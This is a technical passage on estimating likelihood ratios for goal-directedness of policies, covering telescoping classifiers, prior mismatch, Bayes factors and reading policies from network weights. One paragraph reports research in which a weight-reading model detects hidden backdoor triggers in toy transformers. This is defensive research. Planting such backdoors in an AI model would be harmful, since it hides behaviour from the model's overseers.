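Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to divide the gap into small steps. They construct intermediate distributions, which they call waymarks, and train a classifier for each neighbouring pair. With p₀ and p₃ as the original distributions and two waymarks between them, the ratio is

p₀/p₃ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × (p₂/p₃)

The intermediate terms cancel, so multiplying the estimated ratios gives an estimate of the original ratio. Each classifier has a harder task than the original and makes more mistakes, which keep its estimated ratios from growing without bound.

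For continuous data, a waymark sample can be a weighted blend of one sample from each end. For discrete data, it can take some components from one sample and the rest from the other. In the narrow-peak problem, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. In the experiment with correlated pairs, telescoping accurately estimated divergences of up to 80 nats. It also worked on discrete data, in an experiment with grids of alphabetical characters and a divergence of about 35 nats.

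Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, object that telescoping uses each classifier outside the range it was trained on. The classifier for p₁/p₂ is trained only on samples from those two waymarks, but the product requires its ratio at points from p₀ and p₃. They tested this with two narrow normal distributions around −1 and 1 and three waymarks between them. All four classifiers were accurate on the distributions they were trained on but inaccurate on samples from the two ends, and the product was wrong.

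Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters. All three are also co-authors of the later paper.

### One classifier for all the distributions

Srivastava and colleagues replace the chain with a single multinomial classifier, which chooses among more than two classes. The classes are the two original distributions and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. For each point x, the classifier returns a score h for each class, and training turns the scores into class probabilities. If every class has the same number of examples, dividing the ideal probabilities of p and q gives their ratio, just as it does with two classes, so

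ln(p/q) = h_p − h_q

This holds wherever any of the classes can produce x. A broad auxiliary distribution therefore provides training examples in the gap where p and q provide none. In their tests, the method often did much better than telescoping. The classifier still has to learn the scores from a finite sample, and someone has to find a suitable auxiliary distribution.

Choi and colleagues instead transform both sets of samples with an invertible neural network, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and train the classifier on the result. Srivastava and colleagues found that this did not work well on their problems. They point out that an invertible map can't reduce the discrepancy between two distributions, only change its form.

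Researchers still treat estimating likelihood ratios between processes that barely overlap as an open problem. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) belong to a line of work that replaces the separate steps with a continuous path and adds up the change in the log ratio along it. The 2026 method approximates the whole sum in one step. These methods work better for data that can change gradually, such as images, than for lists of discrete actions.

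*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) avoids infinite ratios by dividing p by the average of p and q. For URS and UPS, this relative ratio is twice the ideal classifier output. It is more stable because it can't exceed 2, but true ratios of a thousand and a million become 1.998 and 1.999998. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting the estimated log ratios for samples from both sources, a simple check that also works for policies. If the plot shows two clumps with a wide, empty gap between them, the estimates are probably unreliable.

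### How far apart the processes can be

UPS produces every deterministic policy with the same known probability, so G against UPS cannot exceed the number of deterministic policies. With ten states and four actions, the limit is 4¹⁰, a log ratio of 13.9 nats. The divergence of URS from UPS is an average of log ratios, so it would reach this limit only if URS always produced the same policy. The divergence must have been far lower in Xu and Rivera's ten-state worlds, and a single classifier trained on 10,000 examples is a reasonable choice.

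Their taxi game, in which a taxi moves around a small grid to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination, is different. It has 500 states and six actions, so the limit is 6⁵⁰⁰, or 896 nats. The divergence can pass 20 nats even if the policies look almost random. This would happen, for example, if URS chose one particular action in each state just over 28 per cent of the time, instead of 17 per cent, and otherwise acted at random.

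Xu and Rivera trained their taxi classifiers on 50 policies per class. If a classifier perfectly separates 50 policies from UPS from everything that URS produces, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the policies it assigns to URS are, as a group, at least 17 times as common under URS as under UPS. The highest possible ratio has 390 digits. Fifty policies can't provide enough evidence for a ratio in the millions, so any classifier output that implies one must come from the classifier's form and training.

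### The chain of baselines

Xu and Rivera anticipated part of this problem. If a classifier can tell USS from UPS too easily, they write, its outputs may cluster near 0 and 1 and cause numerical trouble. They suggest going through URS:

G(USS : UPS) = G(USS : URS) × G(URS : UPS)

This is a telescoping estimate with URS as the only waymark. The identity holds for any intermediate process, but it helps only if that process is close to both ends. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, URS is a poor choice because both steps have larger divergences than the direct comparison. The sparsest form of USS diverges from UPS by only 0.07 nats, but it diverges from URS by 0.12 nats, and URS diverges from UPS by 0.19 nats. In the ten-state worlds, USS and URS were so similar that the step from URS to UPS still covered almost the whole gap.

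Xu and Rivera suggest two more processes that might lie in between. Uniform value sampling starts by giving every state a random value between −1 and 1. It then draws a reward function consistent with those values and takes an optimal policy for it. This policy is easy to find because the values already show how good each next state is. Uniform trajectory sampling starts with a random path through the world, draws a reward function that makes the path optimal, and solves for a policy. Both processes still optimise a reward function, so neither is necessarily much closer to UPS than URS is.

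Rhodes and colleagues' method for discrete data provides waymarks that are certain to be close together. Start with policies from URS and replace their actions with random ones, one state at a time. With six actions, the ratio for each step is

6 × P(action in this state | actions in the states not yet replaced)

where the probability is the one under URS. No step can exceed 6, or 1.79 nats. In the two-state world with γ near 1, where the factor is 2, the policy "go to A and stay" shows how it works. Among URS policies that move in B, 17 out of 31 stay in A, so replacing the action in A gives a ratio of 34/31. URS moves in B with probability 31/48, so replacing the action in B gives 31/24. The product is 17/12, the correct value of G.

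Each step requires predicting one action from others, which is much easier than comparing whole policies. But the taxi game needs 500 steps, and their errors accumulate. If URS takes an action one time in six, estimating that frequency from 50 URS policies gives a standard error of about a third of the frequency, or 0.3 nats on a log scale. If the errors in different states are independent, they combine to about 7 nats over 500 states, which is a factor of about 1,000. This calculation ignores the dependence between states, which would take more data to learn.

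Srivastava and colleagues' objection also applies. In the states not yet replaced, the classifiers are trained only on combinations of actions that URS produces. A policy with other combinations there falls outside the training data, so its estimated ratio could be badly wrong.

A multinomial classifier with UPS, URS, USS and some waymarks as classes would avoid the need to train a separate classifier for each pair. Its ratios would also be consistent with one another, because each is a difference between scores from the same classifier. Three separate binary classifiers can violate the identity above, and an evaluator can use the size of the violation to check for errors in them.

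### Tables, graphs and activations

The number of policies a classifier needs also depends on how the evaluator describes them. The most direct description is the action table, which has a 0 or 1 for every action in every state. In the taxi game, it has 3,000 entries. A logistic regression with 3,000 inputs can almost certainly separate 100 such policies perfectly, whatever their labels. It could even separate two groups of 50 policies that both came from UPS, for which every true ratio is 1. Its slopes would then grow without limit, as they do for the two bell curves. Xu and Rivera tried a logistic regression on the policy itself and report that it overfitted.

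They instead used a graph network with two layers of 16 units. It applies the same weights at every state, so it has far fewer adjustable values and can learn from fewer policies. However, two layers carry information across at most two moves between states, so the network can detect that the taxi stays put in a state, but not that a long route leads somewhere better.

The graph networks reached a loss below 0.2 on test policies. At a loss of 0.2, the typical probability given to the correct class is about 0.82, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.5. If the two processes differ by hundreds of nats, the exact ratios would give a loss of practically zero. The networks can therefore classify policies well while missing nearly all of the available evidence. Xu and Rivera also kept only networks with a test loss below 0.6, so they used the same test policies to select the classifiers and to evaluate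 them.

No one can list a large language model's actions in every situation, so for LLaMA-2-7B, Xu and Rivera gave the classifier activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. They fine-tuned one version of the model with a loss on every token (a word or part of a word) and another with a loss on one random token per text, as an analogue of sparse rewards.

Every text yields new activations, but these don't increase the number of policies. If a classifier is trained on activations from two models, one from each process, its training data contains only one policy per process, no matter how many texts are used. The classifier can learn anything that distinguishes those two models, and its output is a likelihood ratio for an activation, not for a policy.

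### Reading a policy from its weights

An evaluator can also give the classifier the policy network's weights, which determine everything the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard found that their classifiers could not identify from raw weights which of two tasks a small linear network had learned. They attribute this to the many ways weights can realise a goal.

One more specific explanation is the symmetry of hidden units. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sends the result to the next layer. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings. In many networks, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output.

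In a linear network, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also doesn't change what the network computes. Training usually starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so both versions occur equally often. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had a hidden layer, the average of each weight into or out of it would then be zero for both tasks, so a linear classifier, which relies on differences between averages, could barely tell the tasks apart. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices together would remove the symmetry and leave only the function the network computes. The classifiers' failure therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the weights.

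Other research shows that weights do contain readable information. Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple statistics of a small network's weights predict its accuracy almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 (cited in Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026, *Weight Oracles*). Such statistics needn't depend on the order of the hidden units. But accuracy is a single number, and predicting it is much easier than describing what a network has learned.

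Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to read the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When it had to simulate a block of the transformer in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45 per cent. It had learned a shortcut that ignored most of the weights. When ordinary code combined the intermediate results, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Another version was trained on about 4,400 networks to answer questions about harmless defects. They then tested it on backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, although its training had included none. Given one network with a backdoor and one without, it ranked the network with the backdoor as more suspicious 81 per cent of the time across four kinds of backdoor.

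General-purpose language models, without being trained for the task, can now identify what some small networks do from their weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of networks that play simple video games. Both models named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

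Most of this success came from the first layer. Each of its inputs stands for a kind of object on a particular square, so the inputs have a fixed order and the symmetry of hidden units doesn't affect them. Inputs that are never active during training keep their small initial weights. Adding up the size of the weights from each square therefore gives a rough map of where the objects appear, which a person can also read.

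Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered the layouts but mostly missed how the games worked. In one game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the movements almost exactly but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger all three times. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the model it tested, describing that model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

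The best evidence that hidden units are no barrier is in Crayton's (2026) *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*. The networks had 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights, and played repeated two-player games. A mid-size language model from DeepSeek had to work out each network's complete strategy from its weights. Crayton checked the model's answers against every possible sequence of up to ten moves by the opponent, and 62 of its 66 answers were right. The model still succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts when Crayton reordered and rescaled the hidden units. By contrast, a set of 22 summary statistics could not distinguish two well-known strategies from each other or from a network with shuffled weights.

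A reader that recovers the policy in this way removes the symmetry, and an evaluator could then estimate G from the policy. For small networks, running the network in every state and recording its actions is easier than reading the weights. Reading the weights would be more useful for large networks, where nobody can test every situation, but these successes all involve small networks.

Weights also create a problem for the comparison with UPS, which produces a table of actions and no weights. To get a network for a UPS policy, the evaluator has to train one to imitate the random table, whereas networks for URS usually come from training on rewards. A classifier given raw weights could then separate the two sets by training method without learning anything about how the policies act.

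## Prior mismatch: class proportions and the populations within each class

Even a perfect classifier depends on its training set, which can differ in two ways from the policies an evaluator will encounter. It may contain a different share of goal-directed policies, or its goal-directed policies may pursue a different mix of goals. People call both prior mismatch. A single multiplication corrects for the share, but no similar correction exists for the mix, because changing the mix changes the hypothesis that G tests.

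### Correcting the class proportions

Random policies cost almost nothing to generate, so an evaluator may well train on more of them. With N₁ policies from URS and N₀ from UPS, the ideal output for a policy is

d = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

Dividing d by 1 − d gives (N₁/N₀) × G, so

G = d/(1 − d) × N₀/N₁

With 1,000 policies from URS and 9,000 from UPS, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Without the correction, every ratio would be nine times too low. Counting each URS example nine times in the loss has the same effect as the correction. The correction multiplies every policy's ratio by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking.

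The share of goal-directed policies in the world matters only when the evaluator turns the likelihood ratio into a probability. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of URS and UPS policies returns 0.95, which is a ratio of 19. If one policy in a hundred comes from URS, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 19 to 99, a probability of 16 per cent. Counting policies gives the same result. Suppose that, of 10,000 policies, 100 come from URS and 9,900 from UPS. If 38 per cent of the URS policies and 2 per cent of the UPS policies get an output of 0.95, that is 38 and 198 policies, and 38 out of 236 is 16 per cent.

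The ratio of 19 is correct, but a reliability curve drawn from these 10,000 policies would make the classifier look badly calibrated, since only 16 per cent of the policies with an output of 0.95 come from URS. The evaluator should either test the classifier on policies in the training proportions or adjust its outputs to the new proportions before drawing the curve.

### Estimating the share from unlabelled policies

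An evaluator with a large batch of policies of unknown origin can estimate the share s that come from URS. The probability of drawing a particular policy from the batch is

s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀ = p₀ × (s × G + 1 − s)

Since p₀ doesn't depend on s, the most likely share maximises the sum of ln(s × G + 1 − s) over the batch. The calculation uses only the classifier's ratios. Machine learning researchers call this task quantification learning. Dax and colleagues point out that it is mathematically equivalent to removing known detector effects from particle physics data.

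In the two-state world with rewards on transitions and γ near 1, most of the information comes from "always stay", because UPS produces it a quarter of the time and URS never does. If 125 policies in a batch of 1,000 always stay, about 500 of the batch come from UPS. The standard error of the estimated share is about 4 percentage points.

This method assumes that the URS policies in the batch follow the same distribution as those in the training set, and likewise for UPS. Suppose instead that every policy in the batch optimises randomly drawn rewards, but half the agents have a discount factor of 0. In this world, these agents produce the same mix of policies as UPS. The evaluator would therefore estimate that 50 per cent of the batch is goal-directed, when the true figure is 100 per cent. The estimate would fit the batch perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

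### Different goals within a class

Mixing short-sighted and far-sighted agents also changes G itself. If the goal-directed class consists of several groups, a policy's probability under the class is a weighted average of its probabilities under each group. G is the same weighted average of the groups' ratios, as long as the comparison process is fixed. For example, "always stay" has a G of 0 for far-sighted agents and 1 for agents with γ = 0, so its G is 0.5 for an equal mixture.

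| Policy | All with γ near 1 | Half near 1, half at 0 | One tenth near 1, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to A and stay | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 | 29/24 ≈ 1.21 | 1.04 |
| go to B and stay | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 | 29/24 ≈ 1.21 | 1.04 |
| always move | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 | 13/12 ≈ 1.08 | 1.02 |
| always stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

None of these columns is a constant multiple of another. From the first column to the second, the ratio for "always move" falls by 7 per cent, while the ratio for "always stay" rises from 0, which multiplying by a constant would leave at 0. "Always stay" is impossible under the first version of the goal-directed hypothesis but only mild evidence against the second.

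The reward distribution has a similar effect. USS differs from URS only in how it weights reward functions, yet with γ = 0.9 the sparsest form of USS raises the ratio of "always stay" against UPS from 0.12 to 0.5. Training length also affects the ratios, even if the classifier doesn't learn to detect it. If training stopped so early that half of the URS policies were still random, the ratios would match the middle column of the table.

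These settings differ between Xu and Rivera's experiments. The small worlds had rewards on transitions and a γ of 0.9, while the taxi game had rewards on states, a γ of 0.99 and much sparser rewards under USS. The taxi classifiers learned from optimised policies trained for 10,000 episodes, or runs of the game, but Xu and Rivera also scored taxi policies trained for as few as ten episodes or as many as 20,000. These choices are all reasonable, but scores from the small worlds and the taxi game concern different populations, even though the formula for G is the same.

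The mix of environments matters less if the classifier receives a full description of each one, as in the ten-state experiment, because each environment's probability then cancels in the likelihood ratio. Rewards don't cancel, because the classifier never receives them and the process that generates the policies averages over them.

### The same problem in Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio between hypotheses that may contain unknown quantities, where the likelihood under each hypothesis is an average over its unknowns. G is a Bayes factor in which the unknown is the reward function. The weights in the average are the prior within the hypothesis, which is distinct from the prior odds between hypotheses.

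Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, shows how strongly the prior within a hypothesis can affect the result. Suppose a physicist measures a quantity that is exactly zero under one hypothesis. Under the other, its value comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. If τ is much larger than the standard error σ of the measurement, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is about

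(τ/σ) × exp(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of the measurement from zero in standard errors. For a measurement three standard errors away, the exponential is 0.011:

| Width of the prior, τ/σ | Bayes factor for zero | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | not zero, by 9 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | about even |
| 1,000 | 11 | zero, by 11 to 1 |

The measurement is the same in every row. A wider prior gives more probability to large values that the measurement rules out, which leaves less for values close to the measured one. Villa and Walker (2015) note in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that if the prior has infinite variance, zero is favoured whatever the data. A significance test would reject zero at the usual 5 per cent level in all three rows, and the disagreement between the two approaches is known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. According to *The Bayesian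 view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026), the only clear consensus about the paradox is that the approaches answer different questions.

More data does not remove this dependence. The prior affects a physicist's estimate of the quantity itself less and less as measurements accumulate, but doubling τ still halves the evidence against zero, however precise the measurement becomes.

Cosmologists face the problem when they ask whether dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, changes over time. No theory sets the range of the parameters that describe such a change. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w₀wₐ Tension* (2026) compared two priors that led to indistinguishable estimates of these parameters, and found that the Bayes factors differed by a factor of about 20 (about 3 in natural logarithm). The paper argues that one formula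 with two priors counts as two models. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) instead derives the prior from a formal rule. The result then doesn't depend on how a physicist parametrises the model, though it still depends on the choice of rule.

Some priors have little effect on the result. In *Does DESI prefer Damped Oscillating Dark Energy over Cosmological constant?* (2026), halving the prior range of one parameter changed the logarithm of the evidence by less than 0.1, because the data barely constrained that parameter. Likewise, the range of the rewards in URS does not affect G.

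For policies, the counterpart of a wide prior is a broad population of goals. Suppose a policy has a G of 1,000 for one family of goals and is never optimal for any other. In a population where that family makes up 1 per cent, its G is 10. An evaluator who tested only that family would report a G 100 times as high for the same policy. When the comparison is with UPS, broadening the population can't lower G for every policy, because G always averages 1 over all deterministic policies.

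### Evidence Networks

*Evidence Networks* (Jeffrey and Wandelt, 2023) trains classifiers to estimate Bayes factors between cosmological models. For each simulation, Jeffrey and Wandelt draw a model's parameters from its prior and use them to generate data. The network receives only the data and a label for the model, just as a classifier for G receives a policy without its reward function. Jeffrey and Wandelt note that the proportions of the two labels act as prior odds, which a simple reweighting can correct. They also note that the distribution of the parameters becomes the prior within each model.

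Their loss makes the network estimate the logarithm of the ratio, L, instead of a probability. The loss is exp(−L/2) for an example from model 1 and exp(L/2) for an example from model 0. If a proportion q of identical examples comes from model 1, the average loss is

q × exp(−L/2) + (1 − q) × exp(L/2)

which is lowest when exp(L) = q/(1 − q). With equal numbers of examples, this is the Bayes factor. A confident mistake costs far more than under the cross-entropy loss. If L is 12 and the example comes from model 0, the loss is about 400, compared with 12 for cross-entropy.

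In the version Jeffrey and Wandelt recommend, the network outputs a number f, and the log ratio L is f + f × |f|. An output of 3 then gives a log ratio of 12, or a ratio of about 163,000, so a narrow range of outputs can represent ratios of very different sizes.

They tested the method on artificial time series with 100 data points and 100 parameters. Only one of the two models included steady growth over time, and an exact formula gave the true Bayes factor. After training on a million examples, an ensemble of four networks had a typical error of about 0.02 in the log ratio, or 2 per cent in the ratio, for ratios spanning many orders of magnitude. With a single network, ratios calculated from cross-entropy outputs had systematic errors when the true ratio was moderately high. The exponential loss reduced these errors, and the recommended version had no visible errors.

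The usual alternative is nested sampling, an algorithm that explores a model's parameters and adds up the likelihood. Unlike the networks, it needs an explicit formula for the likelihood. In tests with different numbers of parameters, the networks were consistently more accurate than nested sampling and used about one simulation for every 100 of its likelihood calculations. Jeffrey and Wandelt also tried estimating the probability of the data under each model separately and dividing the results. On a smaller problem with 20 data points, this gave errors more than ten times as large.

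Finally, Jeffrey and Wandelt applied the method to data from the Dark Energy Survey, which measures how the gravity of matter distorts the apparent shapes of distant galaxies. Neighbouring galaxies can also line up for other reasons, which can bias the results. They compared a model without this alignment to one with alignment of unknown strength, which had a uniform prior from −3 to 3. They trained 13 networks on 20,000 simulations from each model. The recommended loss made some networks overfit, so they used a milder version. The base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor was −0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.3, which favours the model without alignment by about 6 to 1. They present this as a demonstration because they simplified the treatment of systematic errors.

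The uncertainty of 0.3 covers only the variation among the networks. If the data confine the strength to a small part of the range from −3 to 3, doubling the range would halve the evidence for alignment, which would change the logarithm by another 0.3 and raise the odds against alignment to about 12 to 1. No test of the networks could detect the difference, because both figures would be correct for their priors.

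Jeffrey and Wandelt acknowledge that a strong dependence on the prior can be seen as a weakness. They suggest testing how well each model predicts one part of the data given the rest. This takes two networks, one to estimate the Bayes factor for all the data and one to estimate it for the given part alone. Dividing the first Bayes factor by the second gives the evidence from the remaining part. For policies, an evaluator could use the actions in some states to narrow down the goals, then measure the evidence from the actions in the other states.

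This doesn't help much in the two-state world, where one action reveals little about an agent's goal. For "always stay", with the action in A already known, the action in B has a ratio of 0 if all agents have γ near 1. If half of them have γ = 0, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 41/48, or about 0.59. The mix of discount factors therefore matters slightly more than before. In a larger world, the known actions might show whether the agent plans ahead.

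### Reusing simulations for another population

Evaluators can often examine a second population without generating all the policies again. In *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, Hu and McEwen (2026) take parameter values that fit the data under one prior and resample them with weights equal to the new prior density divided by the old one. They use the resampled values to estimate the new evidence.

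Hu and McEwen tested this on the strength of gravitational waves in the early universe relative to the variations in density then. Changing from a prior that gives each factor of ten the same probability to one that is uniform between 0 and 1 lowered the log evidence by about 3, again a factor of 20. Halving the range of the first prior on the logarithmic scale changed the log evidence by only about 0.5. The method reproduced the results of full calculations with up to 6,000 times less computation. It fails if the original sample contains too few values that matter under the new prior, so they check whether a few large weights dominate. In their tests, this check caught the unreliable estimates.

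For policies, the evaluator would save the reward function behind each training policy and weight that policy's loss in the same way. Jeffrey and Wandelt mention such weighting as a way to change the prior of an Evidence Network. Weighting can't make a URS sample represent USS, because URS practically never draws a reward function that is zero almost everywhere. Weighting a USS sample to represent URS is possible but wastes most of the sample. In a world with 40 transitions, where USS chooses the number of rewards uniformly, only one reward function in 40 has a reward on every transition, so only about 125 of 5,000 policies would remain in use.

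### One classifier for many populations

A more flexible approach is to give the classifier an input that identifies the population each example belongs to. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues, 2023) varies the prior during training and gives the network the prior's settings as an additional input. After training, a researcher can change this input and immediately see the result under another prior. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software library for simulation-based inference, supports this method and can also use the same kind of input to encode a different model.

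Elsemüller and colleagues used the method to compare four models of how people make quick decisions. They varied the prior on one feature in 81 ways, trained 20 networks and resampled the experimental data 100 times, which gave 162,000 sets of model probabilities. On simulated data, the networks were almost as accurate as networks trained for a single prior. They estimated that covering 1,000 priors would take 415 minutes with this method and 66,349 minutes (about 46 days) with a separate network for each prior. Some settings of the prior changed which model was most probable. But the networks disagreed with one another far more on the experimental data than on simulated data, which suggests that none of the models could produce data quite like the experimental data.

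The discount factor could be such an input for G. To generate each URS policy, the evaluator draws a discount factor and solves for an optimal policy with it. A UPS policy has no discount factor, so it needs to be labeled with one drawn from the same distribution. Otherwise, the classifier could use the labels to separate the classes. The ideal classifier then returns a separate ratio for each discount factor, and the evaluator can average these ratios with any weights.

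The correct average is of the likelihood ratios, not the classifier's outputs. For "always stay", the ideal outputs are 0.5 at γ = 0 and 0 at γ near 1, which correspond to ratios of 1 and 0. An equal mixture of the two therefore has a ratio of 0.5. Averaging the outputs would give 0.25, which implies a ratio of 1/3.

The training range has to include every population the evaluator wants to examine. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) compared two models that differed only in their priors, which were centred on −2 and 2, and tested several neural methods on data with centres from −10 to 10. One standard method was extremely inaccurate. Another, which learns the likelihood separately from the prior, improved clearly when trained on the wider range. Elsemüller and colleagues recommend larger networks and more simulations if the settings lead to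 very different behaviour.

### Reporting a range of ratios

An evaluator who can't justify one mix of goals can report the lowest and highest ratios over several plausible populations. The ratio for a mixture of these populations is an average of their ratios, so it lies between these limits whatever the weights. The following ranges cover five populations in the two-state world: rewards on states, rewards on transitions with γ = 0, γ = 0.9 and γ near 1, and the sparsest form of USS with γ = 0.9.

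| Policy | Lowest G against UPS | Highest G against UPS |
|---|---|---|
| go to A and stay | 1 | 2 |
| go to B and stay | 1 | 2 |
| always move | 0 | 1.5 |
| always stay | 0 | 1 |

However these populations are mixed, "always stay" is never evidence for goal-directedness, and "go to A and stay" is never evidence against it. Whether "always move" is evidence for or against goal-directedness depends on the population.

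Reporting only the highest ratio would be misleading. Physicists sometimes handle an unknown quantity by choosing the value that fits the data best, which they call profiling. Dax and colleagues note that profiling needs no prior. But if an evaluator profiled the discount factor, choosing between 0 and a value near 1, the ratios in the two-state world with rewards on transitions would average 1.25 over policies from UPS instead of 1. Random policies would look goal-directed on average, because the evaluator would use whichever discount factor gave each policy the higher ratio.

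The share of UPS policies that score at least as high as the policy under test is less sensitive to these choices. It remains a valid error rate whatever goals the classifier was trained on, as long as the evaluator chose the classifier before seeing the result. An unsuitable mix of goals would only make the test worse at detecting goal-directed policies.

Anyone reporting a ratio should specify the population it refers to. For "always stay", a complete statement would be that G is 0.12 against UPS, for exactly optimal policies with γ = 0.9 and independent, uniformly distributed rewards on all four transitions. A reader who thinks sparse goals are more realistic can then see that this figure doesn't apply to them, and calculate the ratio for sparse goals, which is 0.5.

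## Policies that neither process would produce

A likelihood ratio shows which of two explanations fits better, but not whether either fits well. G therefore has a value even under misspecification, when the policy came from neither process. Deployed language models almost certainly came from neither.

### A random path that counts as a device

Orseau and colleagues had their triangle choose among its four moves at random for 100 steps. The negative log-likelihood of its path was 141.6 nats under the device mixture and 144.1 nats under the agent mixture. The path is therefore about 12 times as likely under the device mixture, and equal prior probabilities give a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

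Neither mixture explains the path well. A uniform choice among four moves gives each step a negative log-likelihood of ln 4, or 138.6 nats for the whole path. It makes the path about 20 times as likely as the device mixture does, and 240 times as likely as the agent mixture does. If uniform choice is added as a third explanation with the same prior probability, it receives 95 per cent and the device mixture 5 per cent. The figure of 92 per cent depends on the assumption, stated by Orseau and colleagues, that every trajectory comes from one of the two mixtures "and nothing else".

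"Agents and Devices" notes that both likelihoods are poor for random behaviour. By contrast, when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture needed only 18.0 nats to encode its moves, about half of the 34.7 nats for uniform choice. An evaluator who has both likelihoods can compare each with uniform choice. A trained classifier returns only their ratio, which doesn't show whether both explanations are poor.

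The classifier's ratio may also be wrong. Orseau and colleagues used formulas that hold for any path, so their ratio is correct even when neither explanation fits the path well. A classifier learns from examples, so if neither process produces anything similar to the policy under test, the classifier's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

### Other ways to make a policy

*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026) calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. For G, the model is a mixture of URS and UPS, and its only parameter is the share of policies from URS. Many ordinary ways of making a policy don't fit this model. The table gives examples from the two-state world, with rewards on transitions and γ = 0.9.

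| Process | Behaviour | G(URS : UPS) |
|---|---|---|
| reactive rule | never moves | 0.12 |
| another reactive rule | always goes to A, as a ball rolls downhill | 1.36 |
| imitator of one agent | copies an agent that wants to be in A | 1.36 |
| imitator of a crowd | in each state, copies an agent picked at random | 0.12, 1.17 or 1.36 |
| memorised table | looks up a planner's answers | that of the planner |
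| partly trained optimiser | has learned to stay in A but has never been in B | 0.12 or 1.36 |

Suppose half of the crowd wants to be in A and half wants to be in B. In either state, half of the agents stay and half move. An imitator that picks a new agent to copy for each state therefore produces each of the four policies a quarter of the time, as UPS does. The imitator's policies have an average G of 1, even though every agent in the crowd pursues a goal.

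The partly trained optimiser always started in A during training, so its action in B is still the one set at random before training. The policy is "go to A and stay" if that action is to move, and "always stay" if it is to stay. The score therefore depends entirely on an action that training never affected. Some of Xu and Rivera's taxi policies were trained for longer than any in the training set, so they also came from a process the classifier had not been trained on.

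An evaluator can't tell the memorised table from the planner by its policy. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues include the causal structure in their definition, so a model that produces the right data by the wrong mechanism still counts as misspecified, even though no test on the data can reveal the error. This matters less if G is only meant to describe behaviour than if the evaluator wants to predict what the system will do in situations the table doesn't cover.

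A process without goals can also produce policies that score as high as an optimiser's. In the ten-state world where one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop, a process could pick at random among the other three. Its policies would never include a self-loop, so the earlier classifier, which checks only for at most one, would give them all a ratio of 4.1, or an 80 per cent probability of URS.

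### Language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which teaches it to imitate many writers. They then train it on people's preferences between answers and on tasks whose results can be checked. The finished model is neither a random table nor the solution to a randomly drawn reward function.

UPS would pick a random token after every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token sentence is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. URS produces the same gibberish if every token has its own random reward in every context and all texts have the same length. Relabelling the tokens in any context then leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged, so all deterministic policies are equally probable. USS produces gibberish too, because it also places its rewards at random.

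All three versions of G then equal 1 for every deterministic policy, whether it belongs to a capable assistant or is a random table. URS differed from UPS in earlier examples because of loops and dead ends, which fixed-length texts don't have. An evaluator could give URS more structure by attaching rewards to a text's meaning or effects instead of its tokens. But UPS would still be a very poor explanation of fluent writing, so a high G would show only that the model isn't a random table.

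Xu and Rivera compared more realistic processes by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B with a loss on either all tokens or one token. A classifier trained on these two classes placed models fine-tuned with a loss on ten random tokens between them. A second classifier, trained on the ten-token and all-token models, scored the one-token models as even sparser than the ten-token ones. These results are encouraging, but the three processes differed only in the number of tokens in the loss, and a deployed model differs from all of them in many other ways.

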